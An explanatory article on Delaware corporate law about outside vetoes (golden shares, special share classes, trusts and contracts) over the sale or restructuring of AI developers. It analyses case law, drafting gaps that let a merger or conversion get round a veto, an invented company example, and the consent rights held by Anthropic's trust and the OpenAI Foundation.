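# Outside vetoes over the restructuring or sale of AI developers

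## What is an outside veto over a company's restructuring or sale?

An outside veto is a right to stop a company from taking a specified step, such as selling itself or rewriting its purpose, by withholding approval. Lawyers usually call it a consent right. Its holder is outside the company's management and may be a charity, a trust, an investor or a government. The best-known form is the golden share, a share with little or no economic value that lets its holder block specified decisions. Governments often kept one when they privatized utilities and defence companies in the 1980s and 1990s, according to *Golden Shares and New State Capitalism*, a briefing note from the European Corporate Governance Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration took a perpetual golden share in U.S. Steel as a condition of approving the company's $14.9 billion sale to Nippon Steel.

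Some AI developers have written related arrangements into their own structures. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, has consent rights over the company that makes ChatGPT, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. How much either body can block depends largely on Delaware corporate law, because OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Anthropic's incorporation there is stated on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its application to sell shares to the public.

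### How a company normally changes hands

Founders create a Delaware corporation by filing a certificate of incorporation with the state. The certificate states the company's name and purpose and, if there will be several classes of shares, the rights of each. Under the Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter, it may also require more approval for any corporate decision than the statute does, either a larger majority or a separate vote by one class of shares. Many private vetoes rely on this rule.

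A share class is a group of shares with the same rights. The Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter allows a class to carry full, limited or no voting rights, plus any special rights stated in the company's certificate of incorporation, so a company can separate financial stakes from voting control. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing creates five classes of common stock and offers only one to the public. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the public class as a whole carries 49.9% of the votes on general matters, and a single share owned by the co-founders' company carries the other 50.1%.

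The usual way to sell a whole company is a merger, in which two corporations become one. Under the Delaware Code's *Merger, Consolidation or Conversion* subchapter, each board first adopts a resolution that approves the agreement and declares it advisable. Stockholders then receive at least 20 days' notice of a meeting, and the merger passes if holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock support it. Because the majority is based on all outstanding voting shares, not voting has the same effect as voting no. A company that survives the merger can skip its stockholders' vote if its certificate of incorporation and existing shares stay unchanged and the new common stock it issues is no more than 20% of the amount already outstanding.

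In an asset sale, the corporation sells what it owns but is not itself sold. For a sale of all or substantially all of the assets, the Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up* subchapter again requires board action and approval by a majority of the outstanding voting stock. The board may still drop the sale after stockholders approve it, subject to any contract with the buyer. Moving the same assets into a wholly owned subsidiary needs no stockholder vote unless the certificate of incorporation requires one.

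A buyer can also bypass the board with a tender offer, a public offer to buy shares directly from shareholders. If enough shareholders accept, the buyer gains most of the votes. This is a change of control, a transaction after which a different party can direct the company, even though no merger has taken place.

A company can recapitalize without a buyer by changing its share classes and who owns them, usually by amending its certificate of incorporation. Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* subchapter, in the version in force since August 1, 2026, the board proposes the amendment and a majority of the outstanding voting stock must approve it. If the amendment would damage the special rights of one class, that class also votes separately, even if its shares ordinarily carry no votes. This class vote is the closest thing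 to a veto that Delaware law provides by default, but only stockholders have it, and it covers only changes to their own shares.

### Nonprofit parents and public benefit corporations

A nonprofit parent is a nonprofit organization that controls a for-profit company. In Delaware, it is commonly a nonstock corporation, which has members instead of stockholders, so a bidder has no shares in the parent to buy. But a simple majority of the parent's governing body can amend its certificate of incorporation, unless the certificate gives someone else a say.

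A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose certificate of incorporation names at least one public benefit to promote. Anthropic's certificate commits it to building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains in the long run. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance the financial interests of stockholders, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in the certificate.

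This doesn't give the public any power over the company. Under the same subchapter, directors owe no duty to any person because of that person's interest in the public benefit. A PBC must report on its progress at least every two years, but only to its stockholders, unless its certificate or bylaws require more. Only stockholders can sue over the balancing duty, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth. In a listed company worth $100 billion, a 2% stake would cost $2 billion, so the $2 million threshold allows many more investors to sue.

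A company can also give up PBC status more easily than it once could. In 2020, Delaware removed the special supermajority vote required to adopt or give up that status, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026).

The PBC form does give the board more freedom in a sale. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation who sell control must run a process reasonably designed to get stockholders the best available price, a rule that lawyers call the *Revlon* duty. In *Drakes Landing*, which the Delaware Court of Chancery decided on July 29, 2026, stockholders of MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, tried to hold its directors to that rule. MPower was short of cash, and its board had accepted a rescue by two existing lenders that could raise their combined stake from about 25% to about 85%. The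 stockholders argued that a board committee had not searched hard enough for a better deal. The court held that the *Revlon* duty does not bind PBC directors and dismissed the case. Wachtell Lipton (2026), another corporate law firm, reads the decision as confirming substantial protection for directors.

So a PBC's board can turn down the highest bidder for the sake of the mission. The law protects the board nearly as well if it approves a sale that the mission's supporters oppose, provided that the directors informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and did not make a decision that no person of sound judgment would approve. The court left open whether judges might examine such sales more closely in another case. For now the board and the stockholders decide, and an outsider who wants a veto needs a separate legal instrument.

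### Five powers that are easy to confuse

News coverage of AI companies tends to use "control" for several different things.

Blocking a transaction is the veto itself. The holder withholds consent and the deal cannot lawfully go ahead, however many others favour it.

The power to appoint directors is broader than a veto but weaker. It reaches every decision the board makes, but directors owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders, and a director may back a sale that the appointing body dislikes. Replacing that director takes time. Anthropic's trust began with this power. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised the company on the original 2023 design, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three, and would receive advance notice of certain major actions. They mention no right to refuse a sale.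 The lenders in the MPower rescue negotiated for both seven board seats and a separate list of decisions that needed their consent, presumably because they thought the seats alone would not be enough.

A right to notice is weaker still. Delaware law requires a company to notify every stockholder of a merger meeting, including those who cannot vote. Notice only gives recipients time to object, lobby or go to court.

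The power to stop a product release concerns a company's operations, not necessarily its ownership. For example, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can require a halt to a release. A body could have this kind of power without being able to block a merger, or the reverse.

Someone who sues afterwards has to persuade a judge. They first need standing, the legal right to bring that particular claim, and the deal may have closed by the time the court rules. The 2% rule for PBCs is one example of how restrictive standing requirements can be.

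### Six questions to ask of any veto

A veto that looks absolute in a press release can be weak in the underlying documents. Six questions reveal most of the difference.

1. **Who holds it?** The answer can change over time. President Trump held the U.S. Steel golden share personally, with the Treasury and Commerce Departments next in line after his term.
2. **What triggers it?** Most vetoes cover a list of decisions. The MPower lenders' list ran from share issues, new debt and mergers to changes in the certificate, the hiring and firing of managers, and bankruptcy. A decision that is missing from the list needs no consent.
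3. **What happens if the holder stays silent?** A document may treat silence as refusal, or as consent once a deadline has passed.
4. **Who can override it?** An override lets others change or remove the holder's powers without its agreement. In the 2023 design of Anthropic's trust, a supermajority of stockholders could do this, and Morley and colleagues call the rule a failsafe.
5. **Who can enforce it?** A right that nobody can take to court is only a promise. The agreement behind Anthropic's trust gave enforcement powers to the company and to groups of stockholders who had held enough stock for long enough.
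6. **When does it end?** Golden shares in Britain's regional electricity companies capped any holder's votes at 15%. Once those shares expired, buyers acquired all but one of the twelve companies within two years, according to a 2005 study by the consultancy Oxera that ECGI cites.

### An invented takeover

Suppose a Delaware company called Tern Systems has 100 million ordinary shares trading at $40. The Tern Foundation, a charity, owns 1% of these shares and a single golden share. A rival offers $55 a share in a merger. The company's board and the holders of 80 million shares approve.

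An 80% vote would normally be enough to approve the proposal, however the foundation voted its 1%. The golden share lets the foundation block the proposal despite that majority, though whether its refusal is binding depends on how the share's terms are worded.

If the certificate requires the foundation's consent to "a merger or a sale of substantially all assets", the rival can avoid needing consent by making a tender offer and buying the 80 million shares from their willing owners, because no merger happens. The rival could then vote in a new board, although it would still need the foundation's agreement to merge Tern into its own business. To cover a tender offer, the list of triggers would have to include any change of control.

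The foundation could also lose its veto by failing to respond in time. If it is run by a few volunteers, it might easily miss a 30-day deadline, and the merger proceeds if the certificate treats a missed deadline as consent. If an override clause lets 75% of stockholders cancel the golden share, the rival's supporters have enough votes to do so, but they fall short if the clause requires 90%. Without an override clause, the default rule on class votes helps the foundation, because an amendment that strips the golden share of its rights needs the approval of that class, and the foundation is its only member.

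The veto's strength also depends on who holds it. If Tern's chief executive picks the foundation's trustees, the veto is an outside one in name only. If the trustees are independent but Tern's board ignores their refusal, the foundation has to pay for a lawsuit and file it before the merger closes. Tern's customers and the public mentioned in its mission could not easily step in, since they hold neither the share nor a contract. The right may also expire under certain conditions. For example, if it lapses when the foundation's stake falls below 1%, Tern could end it by issuing one new share to anybody else.

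### Why AI developers adopted such devices, and why investors object

Building advanced AI takes more money than donors are likely to give. Anthropic alone has raised about $141 billion, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Investors on that scale expect votes, which ordinarily bring the power to sell the company or change its purpose. A developer that has promised to put a public mission first therefore needs a way to make that promise last beyond its next funding round. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's founders also believed that outside laws and norms did not yet constrain AI companies as they constrain makers of other powerful technologies. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the aim as helping directors balance stockholders' financial interests against the public benefit when the consequences extend far beyond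 the company. These last two accounts come from the company and its own lawyers, so they are good evidence of why it chose the design but not of whether the design works.

Smaller firms were already familiar with golden shares. The law-practice blog post *Mission Protection for Traditional Companies* recommends them to entrepreneurs who want to protect their company's mission and still attract investors.

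A veto can hurt investors. In the Tern example, the foundation's refusal costs it a gain of $15 million on its own shares and costs the other shareholders $1.485 billion. A bidder who expects a refusal may never make an offer. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its structure could make an unwanted merger or tender offer harder and would limit investors' influence, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which cites CNBC. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that PBC status alone could lead some investors to value the stock at a discount. The British electricity takeovers give these concerns some support, because stockholders received significant premiums once the golden shares were gone. But those companies were regulated utilities with a cap on votes, so they are only loosely comparable to an AI developer. Investors have put vast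 sums into Anthropic despite its structure, so any discount has not been large enough to keep them away.

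## Which legal instruments create a veto, and how can each be bypassed?

A veto over a Delaware company can come from a special class of shares, a supermajority rule in the certificate of incorporation, a foundation or trust that holds the votes, or a contract with the company. Judges read these documents much as they read any agreement, enforcing the words and not presuming special rights that the drafters failed to state. Most ways around a veto therefore begin with finding a transaction that its wording doesn't cover.

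### A special share class

A company creates a special class of shares in its certificate of incorporation. The Delaware Code also lets the board define the class later by resolution, if the certificate gives it that authority. The veto covers a list of actions that the company may not take without the class's consent. An opinion from the Delaware Courts describes a list of twelve, including any amendment to the certificate or bylaws and any agreement that changes the voting power of the protected shares.

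The list binds the company because it is part of the certificate of incorporation, and Delaware courts treat special share rights as contract terms. By default, Delaware law also gives a class of shares a vote on amendments that would harm its rights, so a foundation that owns the only share in its class can block amendments that would weaken the list.

If the company goes ahead anyway, the holder can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's trial court for corporate disputes, for an injunction. To get a permanent one, the plaintiff must show that it is right on the law, that money would be an inadequate remedy, and that the balance of fairness favours stopping the deal (Vice Chancellor Fioravanti, 2024, *Gunderson v. The Trade Desk, Inc*).

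A holder who sues before the closing avoids a dispute over whether to undo the deal and who must cover the resulting losses. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, an act is not invalid merely because the company lacked the power to do it. A court may set aside an unauthorized contract if every party to it is before the court and the result would be fair, but it may also order compensation for the other side's losses. Suing before the closing is realistic because the court can move quickly. In *Gunderson*, it ruled 33 days after the complaint and eight days before the stockholders' vote.

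### A supermajority rule

The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, adopted a supermajority rule when it went public in 2016. Holders of two-thirds of the voting power must approve any amendment to five articles of its certificate, including the supermajority rule itself. Anyone with more than a third of the votes can therefore block such an amendment. An outside body could use the rule only by holding that share of the votes and maintaining it as the company issues more stock.

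Delaware courts apply a higher voting threshold only if the wording leaves no doubt that stockholders intended one. If one applies, a court can block a transaction until the company counts the votes correctly and tells stockholders how many it needs. Stephen Gunderson, a Trade Desk stockholder, asked a court to do this in 2024. He lost because the company chose a type of transaction that the voting rule didn't name.

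### A foundation or trust that holds the votes

A founder can also give the voting shares to a foundation or to a purpose trust, which serves a stated purpose and has no named beneficiaries. According to *Golden Shares and Social Enterprise* (Thomas, 2022, Harvard Business Law Review), a foundation took over the German optics company Carl Zeiss after its founder died in 1888 and still owns it. The American business Organically Grown Company uses a perpetual purpose trust.

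A foundation with half the votes can block a merger, a sale of substantially all the assets or an amendment to the certificate of incorporation by withholding its votes, so it does not need a list of specific vetoes. With more than half, it can usually replace the directors too.

The foundation's founding document binds it to its purpose. The company's board and stockholders cannot amend that document unless its terms give them a say, but someone usually can, so the veto is only as secure as the rules on who appoints the trustees and who may change their instructions. If the trustees vote for a sale that violates the foundation's purpose, the company breaks no rule by accepting their votes, and a court would have to act against the trustees instead.

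### The steward-ownership golden share

Steward ownership is a movement to keep companies under the control of people who work in them or are close to them, rather than outside investors. Thomas illustrates the motive with Etsy, the online marketplace for handmade goods. Etsy went public in 2015. Two years later, investors complained about slow sales growth, and the board replaced the chief executive with a former eBay executive. By September 2021, the share price had risen more than 2,100% since his appointment, but some observers thought Etsy's social mission had disappeared.

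The movement's American golden share model combines a special share class with an independent foundation. It starts with a Delaware public benefit corporation and divides a stockholder's usual rights, giving managers the votes, investors the economic rights, and the foundation the veto.

Voting common stock goes only to insiders, such as founders, employees and sometimes suppliers or customers. They generally receive no dividends on it and may not sell it to outsiders. When a holder stops being an insider, the company buys the stock back at par value, typically a fraction of a cent per share. Investors receive preferred stock, which carries no ordinary votes but may carry consent rights over major transactions. To repay them, the company might use 30% of its after-tax earnings each year to buy back their shares at five times the original price, until it has bought them all.

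The golden share carries no ordinary votes and no economic rights, but its holder can veto any sale or liquidation of the company or its assets. The holder can also veto amendments that change the company's public benefit, alter the rights of its shares, give votes to outsiders or attach economic rights to the voting stock. Only a trust, foundation or tax-exempt body that must use its powers to further steward ownership may hold the golden share, and the people who make its decisions may not profit from them. The Purpose Foundation, a Swiss organization, offers to hold it. The foundation's founding document obliges it to veto an attempted sale, so a bidder would gain little by persuading it that an offer was good for the mission.

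Thomas worries that the model leaves managers unchecked. The foundation can stop them from selling the company but cannot make them pursue its mission, and PBC law only requires directors to weigh the public benefit, not to put it first. Investors have no ordinary votes, so they cannot vote out managers who neglect the mission or enrich themselves. The chief executive of Ziel, a clothing manufacturer that uses the model, reported that many investors were reluctant to put in money without voting rights. Thomas proposes writing measures of social impact into the company's documents and letting investors intervene when the company falls short of them. He also suggests voting trusts and more consent rights for investors.

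Thomas found only two American companies with this structure, Ziel and Creative Action Network, which sells artists' work for good causes. We can't learn much from either about a company that needs billions of dollars. No court had ruled on the model as a whole. He considers its split of votes and economic rights lawful but is less sure about the ban on selling to outsiders and the buyback at par value. In 1938 and 1949 Delaware judges struck down restrictions that seemed to serve only the insiders' wish to choose their fellow owners. A right of first refusal would be safer legally, but the company would then have to match an outsider's price.

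### How a merger can erase a veto

A veto in a certificate of incorporation lasts only as long as the certificate, which loses all legal force when the company merges into another corporation. Mergers also have different statutory voting rules from amendments, so stockholders who could not amend the certificate without the veto holder may be able to remove the veto by merger.

Delaware courts accept this under the doctrine of independent legal significance. Under this doctrine, an action that is lawful under one section of the corporation statute stays lawful even if another section would not allow the same result. In the classic example, the Delaware Supreme Court refused in 1936 to let a company cancel unpaid dividends on preferred stock, which ranks ahead of common stock for payment, by amending its certificate. Four years later, it let another company cancel such dividends through a merger.

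Chancellor Allen applied the doctrine to a class veto in *Warner Commun. v. Chris-Craft Industries* (1989). Time had bought about half of Warner's common stock at $70 a share and planned to acquire the rest in a merger. Chris-Craft's subsidiary BHC owned all 15.2 million shares of Warner's Series B preferred stock, which the merger would convert into Time preferred stock. Warner's certificate required consent from two-thirds of the Series B shares before the company could "amend, alter or repeal" the certificate's provisions in a way that hurt those shares. Warner and Time accepted, for the purposes of the ruling, that the merger would hurt BHC.

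Allen still held that BHC had no class vote. He reasoned that the harm would come from the conversion of its shares, which the merger statute alone authorized. The amendment removing Series B from Warner's certificate was a formality that followed from the merger. A second clause, which required consent to "alter or change" the preferred stock's rights, closely tracked the statute on amendments, and he read it as no broader. He also pointed to a clause that gave Series B a vote on mergers only if its holders would receive a lower-ranking security. He thought drafters who had addressed mergers so specifically in that clause could not have meant the general clauses to cover every harmful merger.

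In 1998 the preferred stockholders of Avatex won a case with similar facts but a differently worded certificate. Avatex had proposed to merge into Xetava, a wholly owned shell company it had created, which would then rename itself Avatex. The preferred stockholders would receive about 73% of Xetava's common stock and lose all their special rights. One series relied on a clause that required two-thirds consent to any harmful "amendment, alteration or repeal, whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise" of the certificate.

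In *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp* (1998), Chief Justice Veasey wrote for the Delaware Supreme Court that those last words entirely changed the analysis. He relied particularly on "consolidation", a transaction in which two companies disappear into a new one. No old certificate survives a consolidation, so the clause had to cover at least some deals in which Avatex's certificate disappeared instead of changing. The merger into Xetava would eliminate the certificate, and the court treated that as a repeal.

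Veasey also told future drafters that a clause mentioning only amendment, alteration or repeal gives no vote in a merger, but that adding "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise" gives the class a vote when a merger removes or changes the protected terms and harms its members. A clause that requires consent to any merger is broader still. The words "or otherwise" are not enough alone. Fioravanti recounts that in 1992 the Court of Chancery denied a class vote under a clause covering changes "by amendment" to the certificate "or otherwise", partly because the clause did not mention mergers.

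The invented company Tern Systems shows how much depends on those few words. It has 100 million ordinary shares, and the Tern Foundation holds its only golden share. Suppose the certificate contains one of these clauses:

- Version A: "The Corporation shall not amend, alter or repeal any provision of this certificate so as to harm the Golden Share without its holder's consent."
- Version B: "The Corporation shall not amend, alter or repeal, whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise, any provision of this certificate so as to harm the Golden Share without its holder's consent."

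Tern's board wants to get rid of the foundation, and the owners of 80 million shares agree. The board forms an empty subsidiary, Tern Two, whose certificate authorizes only ordinary shares, and proposes to merge Tern into it. Every Tern share, including the golden share, would become one ordinary share of Tern Two. The merger would not change the business or its owners.

Under Version A the merger needs just over 50 million votes and gets 80 million. The foundation swaps its veto for one more ordinary vote. Under Version B the merger repeals the terms that protect the golden share, so it needs the foundation's consent. The two versions compare as follows across several transactions:

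| What Tern's board proposes | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the certificate directly | Needs consent | Needs consent |
| Merge into Tern Two and swap the golden share for an ordinary one | Needs no consent | Needs consent |
| Merge and pay cash for the golden share | Needs no consent | Doubtful |
| Convert Tern into a Nevada corporation | Needs no consent | Probably needs consent if Tern dates from before August 2022; otherwise uncertain |

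Cash mergers leave a serious gap in a mission veto. The Avatex stockholders conceded that their clause would give them no vote in a merger that paid them in cash. An investor may regard cash as a fair substitute for shares, but a golden share has almost no economic value, so a company might argue that it could extinguish the veto for a few dollars. A right to refuse any merger would protect the foundation better. Another series of Avatex preferred stock carried that right, but none of it was outstanding.

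A well-worded veto can also fail if the terms of the shares allow a conversion that ends it. Fioravanti cites a 2012 case in which investors in Mary's Gone Crackers lost even though their clause included the merger language. They challenged the conversion of their stock, but the court held that it carried out an existing right rather than changing one.

A merger that avoids the class vote can still be challenged. Delaware judges examine whether directors had the legal authority to act, and then whether they acted fairly. The Warner and Avatex rulings settled only whether the class had a vote. The Avatex investors also claimed breach of duty and bad faith, but the Supreme Court did not consider those claims. Under Version A, the Tern Foundation could argue that the directors used the merger unfairly, but it would have to prove misconduct, whereas Version B would let it refuse the merger without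 doing so.

### Routes that avoid a merger

**Asset sales.** Delaware's statutory vote covers a "sale, lease or exchange" of all or substantially all of a company's assets. A veto that copies those words has the same limits, but drafters can write a broader one. In *Stream TV* (2022), which Fioravanti discusses, the certificate gave a class of stockholders a vote on any "sale, lease or other disposition" of substantially all of the company's assets or of its intellectual property. The Delaware Supreme Court found this language broader than the statute and refused to interpret it by the statute's narrower terms.

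The reference to intellectual property would matter for an AI developer. A buyer may mainly want the code and the model weights, which are the numbers produced by training that make a model work. Without that reference, a developer with large amounts of cash and computing equipment could perhaps sell the code and weights and argue that it had kept a substantial part of its assets.

**Licensing.** A licence lets another company use the technology while the developer keeps legal ownership. A veto over sales and leases may therefore not cover a licence, even one that is permanent and gives the other company nearly everything a buyer would want. Adding "other disposition" to the veto clause helps the veto holder, but the parties could still dispute whether the phrase covers a licence, especially a non-exclusive one. A drafter who cares about who runs the models can explicitly list exclusive licences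 and transfers of model weights.

**Moving the work to a subsidiary.** A company can normally move its assets into a wholly owned subsidiary without a stockholder vote. After that, a veto that restricts only "the Corporation" may not stop the subsidiary from issuing shares to an investor or changing its own purpose. The usual fix is to make the company promise that its subsidiaries will not take the actions the veto covers either.

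UPS reorganized in the opposite direction in 1999, merging into a subsidiary two levels below it. Its stockholders received shares in a new parent with a different certificate. A stockholder objected that the old certificate required a supermajority for "any amendments to or deletion of" one of its articles. The Court of Chancery rejected the claim. The reorganization had technically left the old certificate unchanged, and under *Warner* and *Avatex* the supermajority requirement would not have applied to a merger anyway.

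**New share classes.** Issuing new stock weakens a veto that depends on holding a percentage of the votes. If a foundation has 51 million of a company's 100 million votes and the board issues 10 million new voting shares to other people, the foundation's portion falls to about 46% and it can no longer block a merger alone. The foundation could vote down an amendment to authorize more shares, but the board doesn't need one if the certificate already authorizes enough unissued shares. A golden share keeps its listed powers however much stock the company issues.

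A right to veto new share classes may not apply when the company creates them through a merger. In *Benchmark* (2002), a preferred stockholder challenged a restructuring carried out by merger. The Court of Chancery held that general wording about changes to the certificate, such as the creation of higher-ranking shares, did not give the class a vote on a merger that included those changes.

**Reincorporation.** A company can leave Delaware by converting into a corporation of another state, with a new certificate under that state's law. Until 2022 the holders of every outstanding share, including nonvoting shares, had to approve the conversion, so widely held companies could not use this method. The legislature then reduced the requirement to a majority of the voting stock.

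The Trade Desk's board proposed a move to Nevada in September 2024. Jeff Green, its co-founder and chief executive, had about 49% of the votes, so he needed hardly any other support for a majority but nearly 18 percentage points more for two-thirds. The Nevada certificate would conflict with some of the articles that the supermajority rule protected, and Gunderson argued that the conversion would in substance amend or repeal them. Fioravanti disagreed because the rule referred only to amendments, and another part of the same certificate showed that the drafters knew how to mention mergers when they wanted to. Gunderson had also conceded that a merger into a Nevada company would not have triggered the rule.

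The legislature protected some older vetoes. If a company incorporated before August 1, 2022, any clause in its certificate that restricts mergers also covers conversions, unless the clause expressly excludes them. This did not help Gunderson, because the rule he relied on didn't restrict mergers. A company that incorporated later needs to mention conversion explicitly for its veto to cover it.

### Contracts that bind a board

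A company can also create a veto by signing a contract that requires someone else's consent to certain decisions. But the Delaware Code puts the board in charge of the company's business except where the statute or the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. A private contract is neither, so it was long unclear how much of the board's authority a contract could give away.

Moelis & Company, an investment bank, tested that limit in 2014, the year it went public, through an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis. According to Quimbee's *West Palm Beach Firefighters Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co*, the board needed his approval before virtually any action, he controlled the membership of its committees, and he could in effect choose most of the directors. A pension fund that held shares sued in 2023.

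In February 2024 the Court of Chancery ruled for the fund and held several of the provisions invalid, as Richards, Layton & Finger's *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co* (2024) reports. The court distinguished ordinary commercial contracts, which may limit a company's choices as a side effect, from contracts about how the company governs itself. It placed the Moelis agreement in the second group and found that the agreement interfered too much with the board. The ruling also put in doubt the consent rights in similar agreements at other companies.

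A bill to undo its effects reached the Delaware legislature three months later and became section 122(18) of the Delaware Code. The section lets a company agree with current or prospective stockholders not to take specified actions, or to take them only with the approval of named people or bodies. The board sets the minimum the company must receive in return, which can be as little as a stockholder's promise to do or not do something. The section doesn't limit whose approval can be required to directors and stockholders, so a company could apparently agree with one stockholder that an independent safety committee must approve any merger.

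The new section did not apply to lawsuits already under way, so the Moelis case continued under the old law. On January 20, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the decision because the pension fund had sued too late. Potter Anderson's *W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co* explains that a void contract term, one that the law forbids by any method, stays invalid however late the challenge. But Moelis & Company could lawfully have put the same terms in its certificate, so at worst they were voidable, meaning they stood unless somebody challenged them in time. The fund's claim arose when the parties signed in 2014, and the fund had about three years to sue but waited almost nine. The court also cancelled an award of legal fees, which Saul Ewing's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling* puts at $6 million.

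Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Ruling in Moelis* (2026) stresses that the justices did not decide whether the terms had been valid. The reversal overturns the 2024 ruling but leaves open how far a board could sign away its authority in agreements governed by the old law. In practice, a stockholder who objects to one of those agreements may be too late. The statute settles the question for new agreements. Bloomberg Government's *Delaware High Court Rulings Seen as Staving Off Corporate Exits* describes the reversal as part of Delaware's effort to stop companies from moving to other states, and quotes one observer's guess that the justices saw no reason to provoke a legislature that had already acted.

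Under Section 122(18), a contractual veto is still weaker than a special share class in one respect. A court will not enforce a contract term against the company if the term conflicts with the certificate of incorporation, or if Delaware law would forbid the same term in the certificate. A board and a majority of stockholders could therefore try to defeat the veto by amending the certificate to contradict it. The contract can require the holder's consent to such an amendment, but the holder may have to ask for an injunction before the vote.

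The parties can normally change or end a contract without asking stockholders. This makes mistakes easy to correct, but it also makes it easy for a weak or friendly veto holder to give up its veto. If the company breaks the contract, the law governing the contract determines the remedy, which may be damages or, in a suitable case, an order to keep its promise. Damages are a poor remedy for a foundation that loses no money when the company abandons its mission, so such a foundation should ask for a contractual right to an injunction.

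A contract has an advantage over a golden share if the company moves to another state. Under Delaware law, a company that converts keeps its existing obligations. If it became a Nevada corporation, a promise to obtain the foundation's consent would still bind it, but its Delaware certificate and any golden share created by that certificate would be gone.

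## What can OpenAI's nonprofit parent block?

OpenAI's nonprofit parent holds its powers through a special class of shares and a set of contracts. The shares let it appoint directors and block certain decisions. OpenAI has also agreed with two state attorneys general that the parent will keep those powers as long as it holds the shares.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. The nonprofit managed the subsidiary, so it could decide any question about the business. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would run on its own, leaving the nonprofit to pursue charitable projects. The Delaware Attorney General (2025) announced that OpenAI had changed this plan after her office and California's attorney general prompted it to.

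When the revised structure took effect on October 28, 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the operating company became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group's equity at that point, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

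The Foundation's control over OpenAI Group comes from its Class N stock (unrelated to Anthropic's Class N stock), which carries the sole power to appoint directors, a power to remove them, and six consent rights. With only its 26% stake, the Foundation would ordinarily lose any vote on which the other stockholders agreed. The Class N rights don't depend on the size of that stake, so new investors can dilute it without weakening them. But these rights are narrower than the nonprofit's earlier powers, which let it run the business as well as block decisions.

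### The six consent rights

Paragraph 7 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists six things that OpenAI Group may not do without the Foundation's prior written approval. It quotes much of the wording from OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, so we can compare that wording with clauses that Delaware courts have interpreted.

| Decision that needs the Foundation's approval | Does the quoted wording cover mergers? |
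|---|---|
| Amending the corporate governance guidelines | No |
| Amending Article III of the certificate, which states the mission | No |
| Agreeing to or completing a "Deemed Liquidation Event" or a sale of material assets | Not by name, but the defined term normally includes mergers that transfer control |
| Issuing more Class N stock | No |
| Issuing or creating shares that can vote on directors, with an exception for some Class B stock | No |
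| Changing the certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder's rights | Yes, expressly |

The right over sales is probably the most valuable. It covers any sale of "material assets", a lower bar than Delaware law sets for a stockholder vote. It also covers subsidiaries' assets, so OpenAI Group can't avoid it by moving a business into a subsidiary and selling it from there. The right applies when OpenAI Group signs a deal, not only when the deal closes, which gives the Foundation time to go to court.

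"Deemed liquidation event" is a standard term in venture capital contracts. It usually means a merger that leaves the company's former stockholders with less than half the votes, or a sale or exclusive licence of substantially all its assets. The memorandum leaves the definition to OpenAI Group's own documents, so what the nonprofit can block depends partly on them. A non-exclusive licence would probably not count as a deemed liquidation event or a "sale". Such licences matter at OpenAI because Microsoft's rights to its intellectual property no longer exclude artificial general intelligence (AGI), the advanced kind of system named in OpenAI's mission, as Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) points out. Not For Private Gain is a campaign by a former OpenAI employee and members of two advocacy groups that opposed the restructuring.

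The mission has weaker protection against a merger. Suppose OpenAI Group merged into an empty company it had created. The stockholders and the Class N stock's rights would stay the same, but the new certificate would contain a vaguer mission. The right over Article III mentions only amendment, and under Chancellor Allen's *Warner* ruling such a clause gives no vote when a merger replaces the certificate. The right over sales probably wouldn't apply either, because control would not change hands. The last right in the table does mention mergers, but only for changes that "disproportionately and adversely affect" the Class N holder in that capacity. OpenAI Group could argue that a vaguer mission affects every stockholder equally.

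This gap is narrower than it looks, because a merger starts with a board resolution, and the Foundation can replace directors who propose a merger it opposes. The gap would matter most if the Foundation acted slowly or its own directors supported the change.

The clause that protects the Class N stock itself contains the words "including by way of merger or otherwise". Chief Justice Veasey recommended similar wording in *Avatex*, but his version included "consolidation", the word he relied on most. A court would probably still apply the clause to a merger, since it mentions mergers. It is less certain that the clause covers conversion into a corporation of another state. The quoted wording does not mention conversion, and the rule that extends older merger vetoes to conversions does not apply because OpenAI Group incorporated in 2025.

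The right over new voting shares prevents OpenAI Group from giving investors a say in choosing directors. However, OpenAI Group may issue Class B common stock in an acquisition, and may authorize more of it at any time, without the Foundation's approval. This exception is puzzling because Class B stock wouldn't need one if it could never vote on directors. The drafters may just have been cautious, but whether Class B stock can vote on directors becomes important if OpenAI Group sells shares to the public.

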